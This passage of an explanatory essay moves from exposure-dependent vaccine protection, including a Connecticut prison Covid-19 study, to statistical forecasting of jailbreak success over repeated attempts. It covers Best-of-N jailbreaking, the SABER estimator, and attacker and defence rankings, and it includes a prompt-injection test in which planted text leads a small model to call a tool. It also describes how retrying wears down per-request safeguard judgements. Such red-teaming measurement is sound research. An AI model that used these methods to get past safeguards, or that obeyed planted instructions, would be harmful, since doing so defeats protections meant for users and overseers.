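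Unequal exposure also changes the mix of people who get infected. In the trial with three expected exposures, high-risk people account for 67% of infections in the vaccinated group and 56% in the placebo group. This difference can bias sieve analysis, in which researchers compare the viruses that infected each group to see whether the vaccine blocks some strains better than others. If high-risk people tend to be exposed to different strains than low-risk people, the mix of viruses will differ between the groups even if the vaccine blocks every strain equally well.

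Edlefsen concluded that infection times and types alone generally cannot show whether a vaccine works better in some people or against some strains. They can if everyone meets the same mix of strains, even if some people are exposed more often than others. He still expected the usual methods to be approximately right for many trials. Earlier simulations by Peter Gilbert had found biases of only a few percentage points unless infection was common, but they gave everyone the same distribution of exposure, so they did not test the problem Edlefsen described.

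### Cells, cellblocks and no documented exposure

*Evidence of leaky protection following COVID-19 vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 infection* (Lind, Dorion and colleagues, 2023) used prison housing records to measure exposure. Connecticut's Department of Correction held about 9,300 people at a time in 13 facilities. People in the same cellblock ate and spent recreation time together, and mixed with other cellblocks only if their jobs took them around the facility. Between June 2021 and May 2022, the department ran nearly 88,000 tests for SARS-CoV-2, the virus that causes Covid-19, and found 5,079 infections.

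For each day, Lind and colleagues put residents into one of three categories:

- Cell exposure: a cellmate tested positive.
- Cellblock exposure: someone in the same cellblock, but a different cell, tested positive.
- No documented exposure: nobody in the cellblock tested positive.

The researchers then matched residents in different categories who were in the same facility within seven days of each other, and checked who tested positive over the next 14 days. This matching removes many of the differences in place and season that complicated the comparison of malaria sites. The same person could enter the study more than once, so the researchers counted exposure events rather than people.

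The exposure categories reflected infection risk. While the Omicron variant was dominant, from mid-December 2021, a positive test followed 1.2% of the 13,464 events with no documented exposure, 8.4% of the 5,980 cellblock exposures and 15.5% of the 702 cell exposures. After adjusting for age, date, vaccination and other factors, Lind and colleagues estimated that the hazard of infection was 3.3 times as high after a cellblock exposure as after no documented exposure, and 4.7 times as high after a cell exposure. In the earlier Delta period, these ratios were 2.7 and 9.7.

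The researchers next estimated how much protection residents had in each category. They counted residents as vaccinated if they had received at least one dose of any Covid-19 vaccine, however long ago, and as previously infected if they had tested positive in a Connecticut prison at least 90 days earlier. People with both had hybrid immunity, and the researchers compared them with people who had neither. The table gives hazard ratios (1 means no protection) for the Omicron period, with 95% confidence intervals.

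| Source of immunity | No documented exposure | Cellblock exposure | Cell exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vaccination | 0.57 (0.42–0.78) | 0.69 (0.58–0.83) | 0.96 (0.64–1.46) |
| Prior infection | 0.36 (0.25–0.54) | 0.61 (0.49–0.75) | 0.89 (0.58–1.35) |
| Hybrid immunity | 0.24 (0.15–0.39) | 0.41 (0.31–0.55) | 0.80 (0.46–1.39) |

Vaccination reduced the hazard by an estimated 43% with no documented exposure, 31% after a cellblock exposure and 4% after a cell exposure. For hybrid immunity, the estimated reductions were 76%, 59% and 20%. The estimates for cell exposures are imprecise. The vaccination estimate is compatible with anything from a 36% reduction to a 46% increase, so it does not show that vaccination gave cellmates no protection.

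In direct comparisons between exposure categories, protection from vaccination (p = 0.041), prior infection (p = 0.002) and hybrid immunity (p = 0.001) was significantly weaker after a cell exposure than with no documented exposure. For vaccination, the smaller drop in protection between no documented exposure and cellblock exposure could easily be due to chance.

Immunity gave stronger protection in the Delta period, but that protection again declined with closer exposure. The hazard ratio for vaccination rose from 0.32 with no documented exposure to 0.74 with cell exposure. It rose from 0.21 to 0.59 for prior infection and from 0.05 to 0.29 for hybrid immunity. All three differences were statistically significant (p ≈ 0.03), but they are based on only 264 cell exposures, which led to 53 infections.

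### Could testing explain the pattern?

One anonymous reviewer, whose comments the journal published in the article's *Peer Review File*, thought the results were "neither adequately justified by the analysis, nor supportable by the data". The department had collected the data to control outbreaks, not to study immunity. It tested only about a quarter of residents every two weeks, and its records probably missed many earlier infections. The reviewer also noted that contact tracing had found many of the infections, so the results could depend on whom the department chose to test and how quickly.

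Differences in testing could have produced the pattern. People with an infected cellmate were tested because of that contact, whether or not they felt ill. People with no documented exposure were less likely to be tested unless they had symptoms. Since immunity makes symptoms milder, more infections among immune people could have gone undetected in the second group, which would have made immunity look most effective there.

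Lind and colleagues checked for this by including only residents who had a test during the 14 days. Among these residents, the hazard ratio for vaccination in the Omicron period rose from 0.49 with no documented exposure to 0.81 after a cell exposure. For prior infection, it rose from 0.44 to 0.69, much less than the original rise from 0.36 to 0.89. Unequal testing therefore seems to explain part of the pattern for prior infection, but little of it for vaccination.

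The remaining differences are less certain. A rough calculation from the published confidence intervals, treating the estimates as independent, gives p-values of about 0.06 for vaccination, 0.10 for prior infection and 0.03 for hybrid immunity. The same method roughly reproduces the published p-values for the main analysis. These results support the reviewer's suspicion that a fully adjusted analysis might have too little data to establish the result.

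Because some records of earlier infections were missing, the researchers repeated the analysis using only people who had been in prison since the study began. Prior infection still gave much weaker protection after a cell exposure in the Omicron period, with a hazard ratio of 0.88 compared with 0.38. For vaccination, the ratios were 0.79 and 0.61, a gap that could easily be due to chance. Another check shortened follow-up in the Delta period to nine days. Vaccination then gave the same protection with no documented exposure as after a cellblock exposure (0.31 in both cases), but less after a cell exposure (0.87).

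Another reviewer found the study convincing because protection was weakest after cell exposures in every such check, and argued that only a substantial bias could undo the result. That consistency counts in the study's favour, but the checks reused much of the same data and each addressed only one problem, so several modest biases could still together produce the result. The first reviewer was still unconvinced after the revisions and wanted the abstract to describe the evidence for leakiness as weak. Lind and colleagues instead added that their adjustments might be incomplete and that protection "may be leaky".

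The study makes it likely that immunity protected people less when an infected person shared their cell, but it gives only a rough idea of how much less. The evidence is stronger for hybrid immunity than for vaccination alone.

### What a cell exposure measures

Even perfect testing in the prisons would not have recorded each exposure separately. Lind and colleagues acknowledge that the main difficulty is measuring "viral dose, whether incident or cumulative over time", meaning the dose at one moment or the total over a period. They use exposure categories as a substitute. Someone who shares a cell with an infected person may inhale more virus at a time, for longer and on several nights, but the study treats all of this as a single cell exposure.

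The study's timing rules also make repeated exposures hard to distinguish. To avoid counting the same episode twice, the researchers excluded further cell exposures within 14 days of the first. Residents were supposed to be tested five days after contact, although the actual day probably varied. A positive result showed that a resident had become infected, but not whether this happened on the first night or the fourth. Cellmates might also have caught the virus from somebody else at about the same time. Such shared infections are unlikely to fully explain the decline in protection, which persisted when the researchers left out the first two days of follow-up and when they included only people who had tested negative in the previous five days.

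The category of no documented exposure is even less precise. All 167 people in this category who tested positive during the Omicron period must have caught the virus from someone. Staff moved between cellblocks, and the researchers had no data on staff infections. *Strength and durability of indirect protection against SARS-CoV-2 infection* (2025), a study of California prisons, likewise found that transmission often happened outside residents' rooms and that many infected people had no roommate who tested positive.

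Such gaps could bias the results in either direction. If some people with no documented exposure were in fact heavily exposed, the categories would be more alike than they seem, and the study would understate how much exposure matters. But if vaccinated residents were more cautious or had jobs with less contact, fewer of those with no documented exposure would have encountered the virus at all, which would lower the hazard ratio in that category even if the vaccine did nothing. Caution would have helped much less against an infected cellmate, so protection would seem to fall as exposure rose.

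### Leaky in which sense?

Lind and colleagues use "leaky" to mean that protection depends on exposure. Most of the mathematics uses a stricter sense, in which per-exposure efficacy is constant and cumulative efficacy falls only because exposures add up. The stricter sense does not easily explain the Connecticut figures, because it predicts a steep fall only when most unprotected people become infected, and in the Omicron period only 15.5% of cell exposures led to a positive test.

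If 17% of unvaccinated residents with an infected cellmate became infected, a leaky vaccine that reduced the hazard by 43% would still have a cumulative efficacy of about 41% among residents with this exposure. That is far above the estimated 4% and slightly above the upper confidence limit of 36%. Testing may have missed many infections. If half of those unvaccinated residents had actually become infected, the predicted efficacy would be 35%, just inside the confidence interval but far above the 4% estimate.

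Very unequal exposure could reconcile leakiness with the data. If one cellmate in six received enough virus to infect almost anyone, vaccinated or not, and the other five received hardly any, the vaccine would make almost no difference, yet only about 17% of cellmates would test positive. This is an extreme case, but infected people do vary greatly in how much virus they give off. Alternatively, the vaccine may block a smaller proportion of infections when exposure is more intense. Per-exposure efficacy would then vary, and the simple leaky formula would not apply.

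Studies of households, where exposure is also close and prolonged, give mixed support for the idea that intense exposure overwhelms vaccines. *Effectiveness of BNT162b2 and ChAdOx1 against SARS-CoV-2 household transmission* (2023) estimated that in English households, two doses reduced the risk of catching Delta at home by 9% for the AstraZeneca vaccine and 18% for Pfizer–BioNTech. Among people tested in the wider community, effectiveness was 67% and 88%, respectively. The researchers attributed the difference to longer and more intense exposure at home. But the community figures were for infections with symptoms, which vaccines usually prevent better than infection in general, so the comparison exaggerates the effect of exposure.

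A second English study found much more protection at home. *Association between COVID-19 Vaccination and SARS-CoV-2 Infection among Household Contacts* (2024) followed 472 adults who lived with an infected person, taking swabs at fixed times. Half of them became infected. The risk was 50% lower in people who had received a second dose within the previous three months than in unvaccinated people, and 66% lower in people who had recently received a third. Against Omicron, only three doses gave protection. Vaccines can therefore still protect people in close contact with an infected person, and the time since the last dose may matter as much as the setting. Lind and colleagues grouped all doses together, though the time since vaccination did not differ significantly between their exposure categories.

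They also suggest that exposure may partly explain why vaccines seemed less effective once Omicron arrived. Most researchers attribute the decline to mutations that helped the virus evade immunity. But Omicron also spread more easily, so vaccinated people were probably exposed to it more often or in larger amounts, which would also make a leaky vaccine seem less effective. The two explanations are hard to separate when the virus and the amount of exposure change together.

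### Experiments that set the dose

Researchers can avoid this uncertainty by giving vaccinated and unvaccinated subjects a measured dose of a pathogen, but surprisingly few studies have tested more than one dose. A systematic review published in 2019 searched 5,389 articles and found nine usable studies that measured protection against infection or visible illness at several doses of the pathogen. Another seven measured deaths. Most of the work was on animals, including mice, chickens and ducks.

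The nine studies give some support, though it is limited, for lower vaccine efficacy at higher doses of the pathogen. Seven of them found this pattern. Among the vaccines tested at five or more doses, those against polio and malaria lost efficacy roughly as theory predicted. No animal vaccinated against *Brucella abortus*, a bacterium that infects cattle, became infected, even though the largest dose was about 100,000 times the smallest. A vaccine against reovirus in chickens also showed no decline in efficacy. Four of the nine studies compared only two doses, so they provide little information about the shape of any decline.

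The theory behind the review assumes that each unit of pathogen has its own independent chance of starting an infection. The probability of infection is then:

chance of infection = 1 − exp(−dose × susceptibility)

In the review's simulations, average susceptibility was 0.9 without the vaccine and 0.18 with it, so the vaccine was 80% effective at very low doses. If all vaccinated subjects are equally susceptible, efficacy falls to 72% at a dose of 1 and 17% at a dose of 10, because higher doses deplete the susceptibles, as repeated exposures do. When protection was close to all-or-nothing, efficacy stayed above 40% at the highest doses simulated.

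In this formula, risk depends only on total exposure, so one exposure to ten units is as dangerous as ten exposures to one unit. But the body might clear a small dose before the next arrives, yet fail to cope with the same total all at once. Many weak exposures would then be less dangerous than a single strong one, and a study that recorded only total exposure would not show the difference. An experiment to test this would have to vary the size of each dose and the number of doses separately.

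### More attempts and better attacks

If an exposure corresponds to an attempt on an AI safeguard, the strength of the exposure corresponds to the quality of the attack. An attacker who makes ten independent attempts with a method that works 1% of the time is about as likely to succeed at least once as an attacker who makes a single attempt with a method that works 10% of the time. The number of attackers who succeeded is therefore not enough to tell the two situations apart.

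Limiting the number of attempts would help against the first attacker but hardly at all against the second, who poses the same risk with a single attempt. Stopping the second attacker requires a safeguard that recognises the better method.

Adjusting a refusal rate for the number of attempts accounts for no other difference between attackers. If a developer measures a 99% block rate against ordinary users and a 90% block rate against specialists, no value of k converts one figure into the other, because both describe single attempts. If the specialists also try more often, the two groups' total successes are even harder to compare. The comparison between cellblocks and cells has a similar problem, because closeness, duration and repetition of exposure probably all increased together.

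Testers can separate the two effects by choosing several fixed attack methods and running each one at different numbers of attempts on the same goals. If S is the share of goals achieved within k attempts and p is the method's chance of success per attempt, then with independent attempts and equally difficult goals:

−ln(1 − S) = −k × ln(1 − p)

On a graph of the left-hand side against the number of attempts, k, each method gives a straight line through zero, and a better method gives a steeper line. After ten attempts, the left-hand side is about 0.1 for the 1% method and about 1 for the 10% method. The 1% method takes about a hundred attempts to reach 1. If the line flattens as k grows, some goals are probably harder than others, or repeated attempts tend to fail together. If it curves upwards, later attempts are succeeding more often, which can happen when an attacker learns from failure.

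## The SABER study: predicting 1,000 jailbreak attempts from 100

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking*, Hughes, Price and colleagues (2024) measured how often one attack method succeeded within a given number of attempts, from one to 10,000. They took 159 harmful requests from HarmBench, a standard test set. A program sent each request to a model repeatedly, with small random changes to the text, until the model gave harmful help or the attempts ran out. An automated grader flagged possible successes, and the researchers read every flagged reply to remove the grader's mistakes. They counted a reply as a success if it gave relevant information, even if incomplete.

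Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave harmful help on 0.6% of the requests when asked once in the original wording. With the random changes, the attack succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and on 78% within 10,000. A single block rate cannot produce both figures. If every attempt on every request had the same chance of success, 41% within 100 attempts would mean a chance of about 0.5% per attempt. The attack would then have succeeded on more than 99% of requests within 1,000 attempts and on all of them well before 10,000, but it still failed on about 35 of the 159 requests after 10,000 attempts.

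The growth roughly followed a power law. If S is the share of requests on which the attack succeeds within N attempts, then:

−ln(S) = a × N^(−b)

The constants a and b depend on the model and the attack. The two figures for Claude 3.5 Sonnet give a b of about 0.28, so a tenfold increase in attempts roughly halves −ln(S). When S is close to 1, −ln(S) nearly equals the share of requests not yet jailbroken. Under a power law, each tenfold increase in attempts shrinks that share by the same factor. The share would shrink far faster under a uniform block rate, because it would fall by the same factor each time the attacker added a fixed number of attempts.

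Hughes and colleagues also made forecasts, fitting the power law to the first 1,000 attempts to predict success at the end of the experiment, after 10,000 attempts for text and 7,200 for images and audio. The forecasts missed by 4.6 percentage points on average and were consistently too low for the models on which the attack had the most success by the end.

### Easy goals and hard goals

Differences between goals can explain the slow growth. In a test with equal numbers of easy and hard goals, each attempt might succeed 20% of the time on an easy goal and 0.2% of the time on a hard one. With one attempt per goal, about 10% succeed, so the block rate is about 90%. If that rate applied to every goal, attackers would achieve 88% of the goals within 20 attempts. Instead, they achieve about 51%, because they achieve nearly all the easy goals but only about 4% of the hard ones.

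Almost all the goals still unmet after 20 attempts are hard. The next attempt on one of them succeeds about 0.4% of the time, so the block rate has risen from 90% to 99.6% even though the safeguard hasn't changed.

This makes the block rate in a service's logs hard to interpret. If every attacker in the example makes only one attempt, the logged block rate is 89.9%. If attackers stop when they succeed or after 20 failures, it is 95.8%, because the hard goals now account for most of the attempts. If they give up only after 100 failures, it is 98.8%. The safeguard therefore looks strongest against the most persistent attackers, even though they achieve the most goals.

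Nguyen and colleagues warn that applying the simple formula to the average success rate gives a different result from averaging the chance of success over different requests. If attempts are independent and requests differ in difficulty, the simple formula always gives the higher figure. For the same mathematical reason, a leaky vaccine leaves more people infected than a vaccine with the same average efficacy but uneven protection.

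Data from the Best-of-N experiment support this explanation. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues examined the requests one at a time. For each request, the chance that every attempt would fail dropped exponentially as the number of attempts grew, as it should when the chance of success per attempt is fixed. The power law appeared only in the average, because a few very hard requests took far more attempts than the rest. The explanation also accounts for an exception, the small open model Llama 3 8B. Success against it rose faster than any power law because there was no group of very hard requests to slow the average, and the attack succeeded on every request within the allowed attempts.

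The difficulty of a jailbreak also seems to depend partly on the request. Hughes and colleagues ranked the requests by the number of attempts each had needed, and the rankings for different models usually correlated at 0.6 to 0.8. The correlations were only 0.3 to 0.5 for a model with an unusual kind of safety training, so the safeguard also affects which requests are difficult.

### A continuous range of difficulty

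Real goals do not fall neatly into two groups. Mingqian Feng and colleagues at the University of Rochester and Microsoft assume a continuous range in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, the 2026 paper that introduced SABER. The name stands for "scaling-aware Best-of-N estimation of risk". SABER treats each goal as having its own fixed chance of success per attempt, θ, and assumes that these chances follow a beta distribution, the family that malaria researchers used for uneven responses to a vaccine. Its density is proportional to:

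θ^(α−1) × (1 − θ)^(β−1)

The two parameters, α and β, set the distribution's shape. The average chance of success is α/(α + β). A small α means many goals have a chance close to zero, and a small β means many have a chance close to one.

The beta distribution makes it easy to follow the surviving goals. A goal with chance θ survives j attempts with probability (1 − θ)^j. Multiplying the density by this probability only raises the exponent of (1 − θ), so the surviving goals again follow a beta distribution, with β + j in place of β. The average chance that the next attempt on a surviving goal succeeds is therefore:

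α / (α + β + j)

This chance falls as failures accumulate, as it did in the example with two groups. After many failures it is close to α/j, so doubling the number of failures roughly halves it.

The share of goals that survive N attempts is the product of the chances of surviving each one:

β/(α + β) × (β + 1)/(α + β + 1) × … × (β + N − 1)/(α + β + N − 1)

The later factors are close to 1 − α/j. Adding up their logarithms gives roughly −α × ln(N), which means that the product shrinks in proportion to N^(−α). With the constant included, the result for large N is:

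share of goals surviving N attempts ≈ Γ(α + β)/Γ(β) × N^(−α)

Here Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to non-whole numbers. This is the power law that Hughes and colleagues had found by experiment, with α in place of b. Schaeffer and colleagues had already derived it for the beta distribution. They also proved, under mild conditions, that an average follows a power law only if the distribution of chances has a similar shape near zero.

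The table shows the growth when α is 0.4 and β is 4, values that Feng and colleagues use in their simulations. The average chance of success is then 9%.

| Attempts per goal | Goals achieved | Forecast from a uniform 9% chance | Chance that the next attempt on a surviving goal succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9% | 9% | 7.4% |
| 10 | 41% | 61% | 2.8% |
| 100 | 74% | 99.99% | 0.38% |
| 1,000 | 89% | 100% | 0.04% |
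| 10,000 | 96% | 100% | 0.004% |

Each tenfold increase in attempts eventually leaves about 40% of the surviving goals unbroken, because 10^(−0.4) is about 0.4. A larger α makes attack success grow faster. One passage in the paper associates a small α with rapid growth, which contradicts the paper's formula.

The large-N approximation is inaccurate when the number of attempts is small. At ten attempts, it gives 33% instead of 41%. Replacing N with N + β + (α − 1)/2 corrects nearly all of the error.

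The uniform forecast is correct if every attempt is aimed at a different goal, chosen at random, because each attempt then has the same 9% chance and no attempt follows a failure on the same goal. The chance of at least one success in ten attempts is then 61%, compared with 41% if all ten are aimed at one randomly chosen goal. Feng and colleagues derive both cases. A rate pooled over goals can therefore predict how often people who each try once will succeed, but it overstates the chances of one person who keeps trying for the same goal.

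### Fitting the curve to 100 attempts

To use SABER, a tester makes a modest number of attempts, n, on each goal, counts the successes, and forecasts success within a larger number, N. Treating each goal's observed success rate as its true chance would be the simplest method, but it would rule out any later success on a goal that had none in 100 attempts. Under the distribution in the table, 26% of goals are not achieved in 100 attempts, and an attacker who kept going would achieve about 60% of these by the 1,000th attempt.

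SABER avoids this mistake by estimating the distribution rather than each goal's chance. If the chances follow a beta distribution, the probability of seeing exactly s successes in n attempts on a goal is:

C(n, s) × B(s + α, n − s + β) / B(α, β)

C(n, s) is the number of ways to arrange s successes among n attempts, and B is the beta function, which makes the probabilities add up to one. Statisticians call this the beta-binomial distribution. SABER uses the α and β that make the observed counts for all the goals most likely. Goals with a few successes indicate how common low chances of success are, and the fitted curve extends that pattern to goals with no successes.

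The tester can put the fitted α and β straight into the formula for surviving goals. Feng and colleagues usually got better results from a version they call the anchored estimator, which starts from the share that actually survived the n attempts:

share surviving N attempts = share surviving n attempts × (n/N)^α

If 26.4% of goals survive 100 attempts and α is 0.4, the forecast for 1,000 attempts is that 26.4% × 0.398, or 10.5%, will survive and 89.5% will be achieved. The exact figure is 89.4% achieved. Because the forecast starts from an observed share, it doesn't need β, and it corrects for some of the difference between the real goals and a perfect beta distribution.

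Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models*, had already used the beta-binomial fit to forecast success on jailbreaks, mathematics problems and programming tasks. They compared it with fitting a straight line to the logarithms, as in the Best-of-N study. The straight-line method can be unreliable because the points all come from the same attempts, so they are not independent, and some are much noisier than others. With little data, the line sometimes predicted success rates above 100%.

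Kazdan and colleagues also show that the fit remains valid when the tester chooses the next goal based on earlier results. The same reasoning covers attackers who stop once they succeed. An operator who could match messages to goals could therefore count attempts and successes separately for each goal and avoid the problem of the misleading log. This works only if each goal's chance of success stays fixed, and Kazdan and colleagues explicitly exclude jailbreaks that build on earlier attempts.

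### The test

Feng and colleagues tested SABER on the same 159 HarmBench requests. They used three automated attackers:

- a program that makes random changes to the text, as in the Best-of-N experiment
- ADV-LLM, a model trained to write text to add to a request
- Jailbreak-R1, a model trained to rewrite the request

The targets were GPT-4.1-mini and the open model Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. One grader was a model trained for HarmBench, and the other was GPT-4.1-mini with written instructions. This gave 12 combinations of attacker, target and grader.

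For each combination, the researchers made 10,000 attempts on every request, enough to measure success within 1,000 attempts accurately. They then drew 100 of those attempts per request at random, made a forecast from these alone, and repeated this five times. The table shows the average results with the HarmBench grader.

| Attacker | Target | Simple baseline | SABER forecast for 1,000 attempts | Observed |
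|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random changes | GPT-4.1-mini | 77.2% | 89.4% | 92.6% |
| Random changes | Llama-3.1-8B | 81.1% | 96.4% | 97.6% |
| ADV-LLM | GPT-4.1-mini | 63.4% | 74.3% | 75.2% |
| ADV-LLM | Llama-3.1-8B | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | GPT-4.1-mini | 97.5% | 99.7% | 99.97% |
| Jailbreak-R1 | Llama-3.1-8B | 86.5% | 96.4% | 98.7% |

Over all 12 combinations, SABER's forecasts were off by an average of 1.66 percentage points, compared with 12.04 for the baseline, which treats each observed rate as the true chance. The baseline is a low standard because it forecasts 99.996% for 1,000 attempts if a request had one success in 100, and zero if it had none. Its forecast is therefore effectively the share of requests that succeeded at least once in the first 100 attempts, and its average error of 12 points is how much that share grew by 1,000 attempts. SABER predicted most of that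 growth, which is a more useful description of its achievement than the 86% reduction in error that the paper reports.

Most of the remaining errors understate the risk. SABER's forecast was too low in nine of the 12 combinations and too high in two. The largest error was for random changes against GPT-4.1-mini with the instructed grader, where SABER forecast 82.5% and the observed figure was 88.6%. An error that is small in percentage points can also be large relative to the share of requests that survive. For Jailbreak-R1 against Llama, SABER predicted that 3.6% of requests would survive 1,000 attempts, but only 1.3% did.

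Measuring more attempts per request improved SABER's forecasts somewhat. Raising the number from 50 to 200 reduced the average error at 1,000 attempts from 2.3 points to 1.3. Using fewer requests made the forecasts worse. With 100 attempts per request, the error rose from 1.7 points with all 159 requests to 2.1 with 80 and 2.9 with 40. If the total is fixed at about 8,000 attempts, how a tester divides them hardly matters. The error was 2.27 points with 200 attempts on each of 40 requests and 2.15 with 50 on each of 159.

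Feng and colleagues also let the number of attempts per request vary at random between 1 and 100, to imitate the uneven data that an online service might collect. From these data they forecast success against GPT-4.1-mini within 200 attempts. SABER's errors averaged 2.5 points over the six combinations of attacker and grader, while the baseline's averaged 13.8. With real users, who choose their goals and decide when to give up, the number of attempts would depend on how hard the request was, but in this test it did not.

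All of these results depend on the grader. With random changes against Llama, the HarmBench grader counted success on 97.6% of requests within 1,000 attempts, and the instructed grader on 88.0%. That difference is nearly six times SABER's average error. SABER forecasts successes as the grader counts them, so if the grader occasionally marks a harmless reply as a success, the fit will treat some requests as hard but achievable when the attack never actually succeeds on them.

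### Rankings that reverse

When two attacks have different values of α, the one more likely to succeed in a single attempt may be less likely to succeed within a hundred. Against GPT-4.1-mini with the HarmBench grader, ADV-LLM was ahead of random changes on the first attempt, but random changes had overtaken it by the fifteenth. The fitted distributions explain this reversal, with α at 0.16 and β at 0.44 for ADV-LLM, and α at 0.37 and β at 2.14 for random changes. The next table shows the success rates these values imply.

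| Attempts per request | ADV-LLM | Random changes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 27% | 15% |
| 5 | 43% | 38% |
| 15 | 52% | 56% |
| 100 | 65% | 77% |
| 1,000 | 76% | 90% |

Both of ADV-LLM's parameters are well below one, which means it succeeds almost every time on some requests and almost never on many others. Protection against it is close to all-or-nothing, so repeating the attack adds fairly little. Random changes seldom work on the first try, but fewer requests have a near-zero chance of yielding to them, so repetition raises their success rate more.

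*Fair ASR* (He, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found a similar reversal with different attacks. The study gave 11 attacks the same number of calls to the target model. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP, in which a second model revises each prompt, succeeded on 60.5% of requests within five calls, compared with 43.5% for random changes. Within 100 calls, random changes succeeded on 96.0% and TAP on 91.5%. TAP learns from earlier replies, so SABER's assumption of a fixed chance of success does not hold for it, but the warning about rankings still applies.

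The ranking of two safeguards can also reverse when attackers make repeated attempts. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 100 attempts on each of 100 requests against each of two defences for the same model. The first defence stopped 99.8% of attempts and the second 95.6%, so about 20 attempts succeeded against the first and about 440 against the second. But the 20 successes were spread over 12 requests, while the 440 were concentrated on 10. Judged by block rate, the second defence looks about 20 times worse, but a persistent attacker would find little difference between them.

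### How many attempts does it take?

The anchored formula can also run in reverse, to estimate the number of attempts needed for a target success rate, τ:

N = n × (share surviving n attempts / (1 − τ))^(1/α)

Feng and colleagues used 200 attempts per request to estimate how many it would take to succeed on 95% of requests. With random changes against Llama, the formula predicted 466 attempts, and the observed number was 484. The formula was less accurate with Jailbreak-R1. It predicted 382 attempts for Llama, where the observed number was 320, and 197 for GPT-4.1-mini, where it was 223. The prediction of 197 is below the 200 attempts already made.

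These targets were also close to the measured range, since even 484 is less than two and a half times 200. Predictions of attempt counts further beyond that range are much less reliable, because the exponent 1/α magnifies errors. In the example with 26.4% of goals surviving 100 attempts and an α of 0.4, reaching 95% success would take about 6,400 attempts. If the true α were 0.35, it would take about 11,600, and if it were 0.45, about 4,000. The same uncertainty barely affects a forecast for a fixed number of attempts, such as 1,000, where the success rate would be between 88% and 91%.

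Predicting how long a safeguard will hold therefore requires a more precise estimate of α than predicting how often it will fail within a given number of attempts.

### How far the forecast reaches

SABER shows that a test with 100 attempts per goal can predict the result of 1,000 fairly accurately when the attacker, model and grader stay the same. It uses a distribution of the chance of success across goals instead of assuming that every goal has the same chance. To estimate this distribution, testers need to make repeated attempts on each goal and record how many succeed.

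The evidence does not extend much beyond a tenfold increase. Kazdan and colleagues note that leading developers need forecasts for several orders of magnitude more attempts than the study tested. With 10,000 samples per problem, they could not measure chances below about one in 10,000, which determine what happens over millions of attempts. Biroli (2026), in *Escaping Alignment*, disputes that success follows a power law with a constant exponent.

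The results also depend on which requests are tested. Feng and colleagues warn that the fitted α and β describe the chosen set of requests under one combination of attacker, model and grader, and are "not universal constants". If a tester doubled a test set by adding requests on which the attack could never succeed, the block rate would rise and success would level off at 50% instead of approaching 100%, even though the safeguard was the same. A developer who measures α on HarmBench therefore cannot assume that it applies to the requests that worry them most, such as those about biological weapons. They would need to make repeated attempts on a set of those requests and fit the distribution again.

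## Two assumptions under test: independent attempts and the shape of the tail

SABER's forecasts assume that attempts on the same goal are independent and that the goals' chances of success follow a beta distribution. A forecast from 100 attempts to 1,000 can stay accurate despite small errors in either assumption, but the same errors may matter a great deal in a forecast to a million.

### New prompts and resent prompts

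An attempt's success depends partly on luck, both in how well the prompt's wording works and in how the model happens to reply to it. Writing a new prompt each time varies both, while resending the same prompt varies only the reply and may leave the attacker stuck with a bad wording.

Aljumaily, Alseelawi and Alshabandar (2026), in *Treating the Model as an Untrusted Component*, estimated how much this matters for prompt injection. They asked Qwen2.5-1.5B, a very small open model, to summarise text containing a planted instruction to use a software tool, and collected two replies to each prompt. They calculated a dispersion ratio, which compares how much the number of successes varies between prompts with how much it would vary by chance. Independent replies would give a ratio of 1. The researchers measured 1.24, which they describe as close to independent.

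That description is generous, because the ratio depends on the number of replies per prompt. If there are m replies to each prompt and any two of them have a correlation of ρ, then:

dispersion ratio = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

The ratio cannot exceed 2 with two replies per prompt, even if the second always matches the first. A ratio of 1.24 therefore implies a correlation of 0.24, and ten replies per prompt with the same correlation would give a ratio of about 3.2.

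The most effective type of wording worked about half the time. From this, Aljumaily and colleagues calculated that an attacker who used a new prompt of that type each time would have a 99.6% chance of succeeding at least once in ten attempts. For an attacker who sent the same prompt ten times, the figure was 93.6%, with a 95% interval of 82.2% to 98.9%. The chance that all ten attempts fail is therefore 16 times as high with the repeated prompt (6.4% against 0.4%). Both figures are extrapolated from single attempts, because the researchers did not run series of ten.

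Biroli collected far more data on the same question, using five open models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. The requests came from AdvBench, a standard set of harmful requests, with 400 used for two of the models and 100 for the other three. Biroli created variants of each request by adding random noise to the numbers that represent its words inside the model, then sampled many replies to each variant. The table shows what the fitted values imply for a typical request to Qwen2.5-3B.

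| Replies sampled | Success if every reply is to a new variant | Success if all replies are to one variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 10 | 39% | 29% |
| 100 | 99% | 66% |

Biroli proves that, for a given number of replies, repeating one variant never gives the attacker a better chance of success than using new ones. A figure for "success within 100 attempts" is therefore ambiguous unless the tester says what changed between attempts.

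Sometimes nothing changes from one attempt to the next. Zhang and colleagues discovered that in one part of their experiment, 100 attempts per request had amounted to a single attempt, because they had used the same prompt each time and turned off the randomness in the model's replies. They turned the randomness back on and repeated the whole experiment. They now recommend counting the distinct replies to each request.

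The setting meant to remove randomness from a model's answers does not always remove all of it. Using that setting, Monteuuis, Chen and Petit (2026) asked two commercial models 20 harmless questions, ten times each. The answers were identical 98.5% of the time for Claude Haiku 4.5, but only 58.5% of the time for Claude Sonnet 4.6.

A safeguard's decision can also vary between attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested SAGE, a defence in which the model judges each request before answering it. Every attempt produces a new judgement, so an attacker can keep trying until the model makes a mistake. When the researchers turned off the model's randomness, the share of requests on which attackers succeeded fell much further with SAGE than with no defence. Measured as a percentage of the starting share, the fall was 29 to 82 points larger with SAGE on four models. Another defence used a separate model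 with a fixed verdict, so resending a blocked prompt did not help the attacker. With that defence, the difference from no defence was between −5 and 25 points.

### Counting only attacks that work every time

Monteuuis and colleagues, who work at Qualcomm, count a jailbreak prompt as successful only if all k evaluations of it find a harmful reply. If each evaluation independently has a probability p of doing so, the two ways of counting are:

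- at least one success in k: 1 − (1 − p)^k
- success every time: p^k

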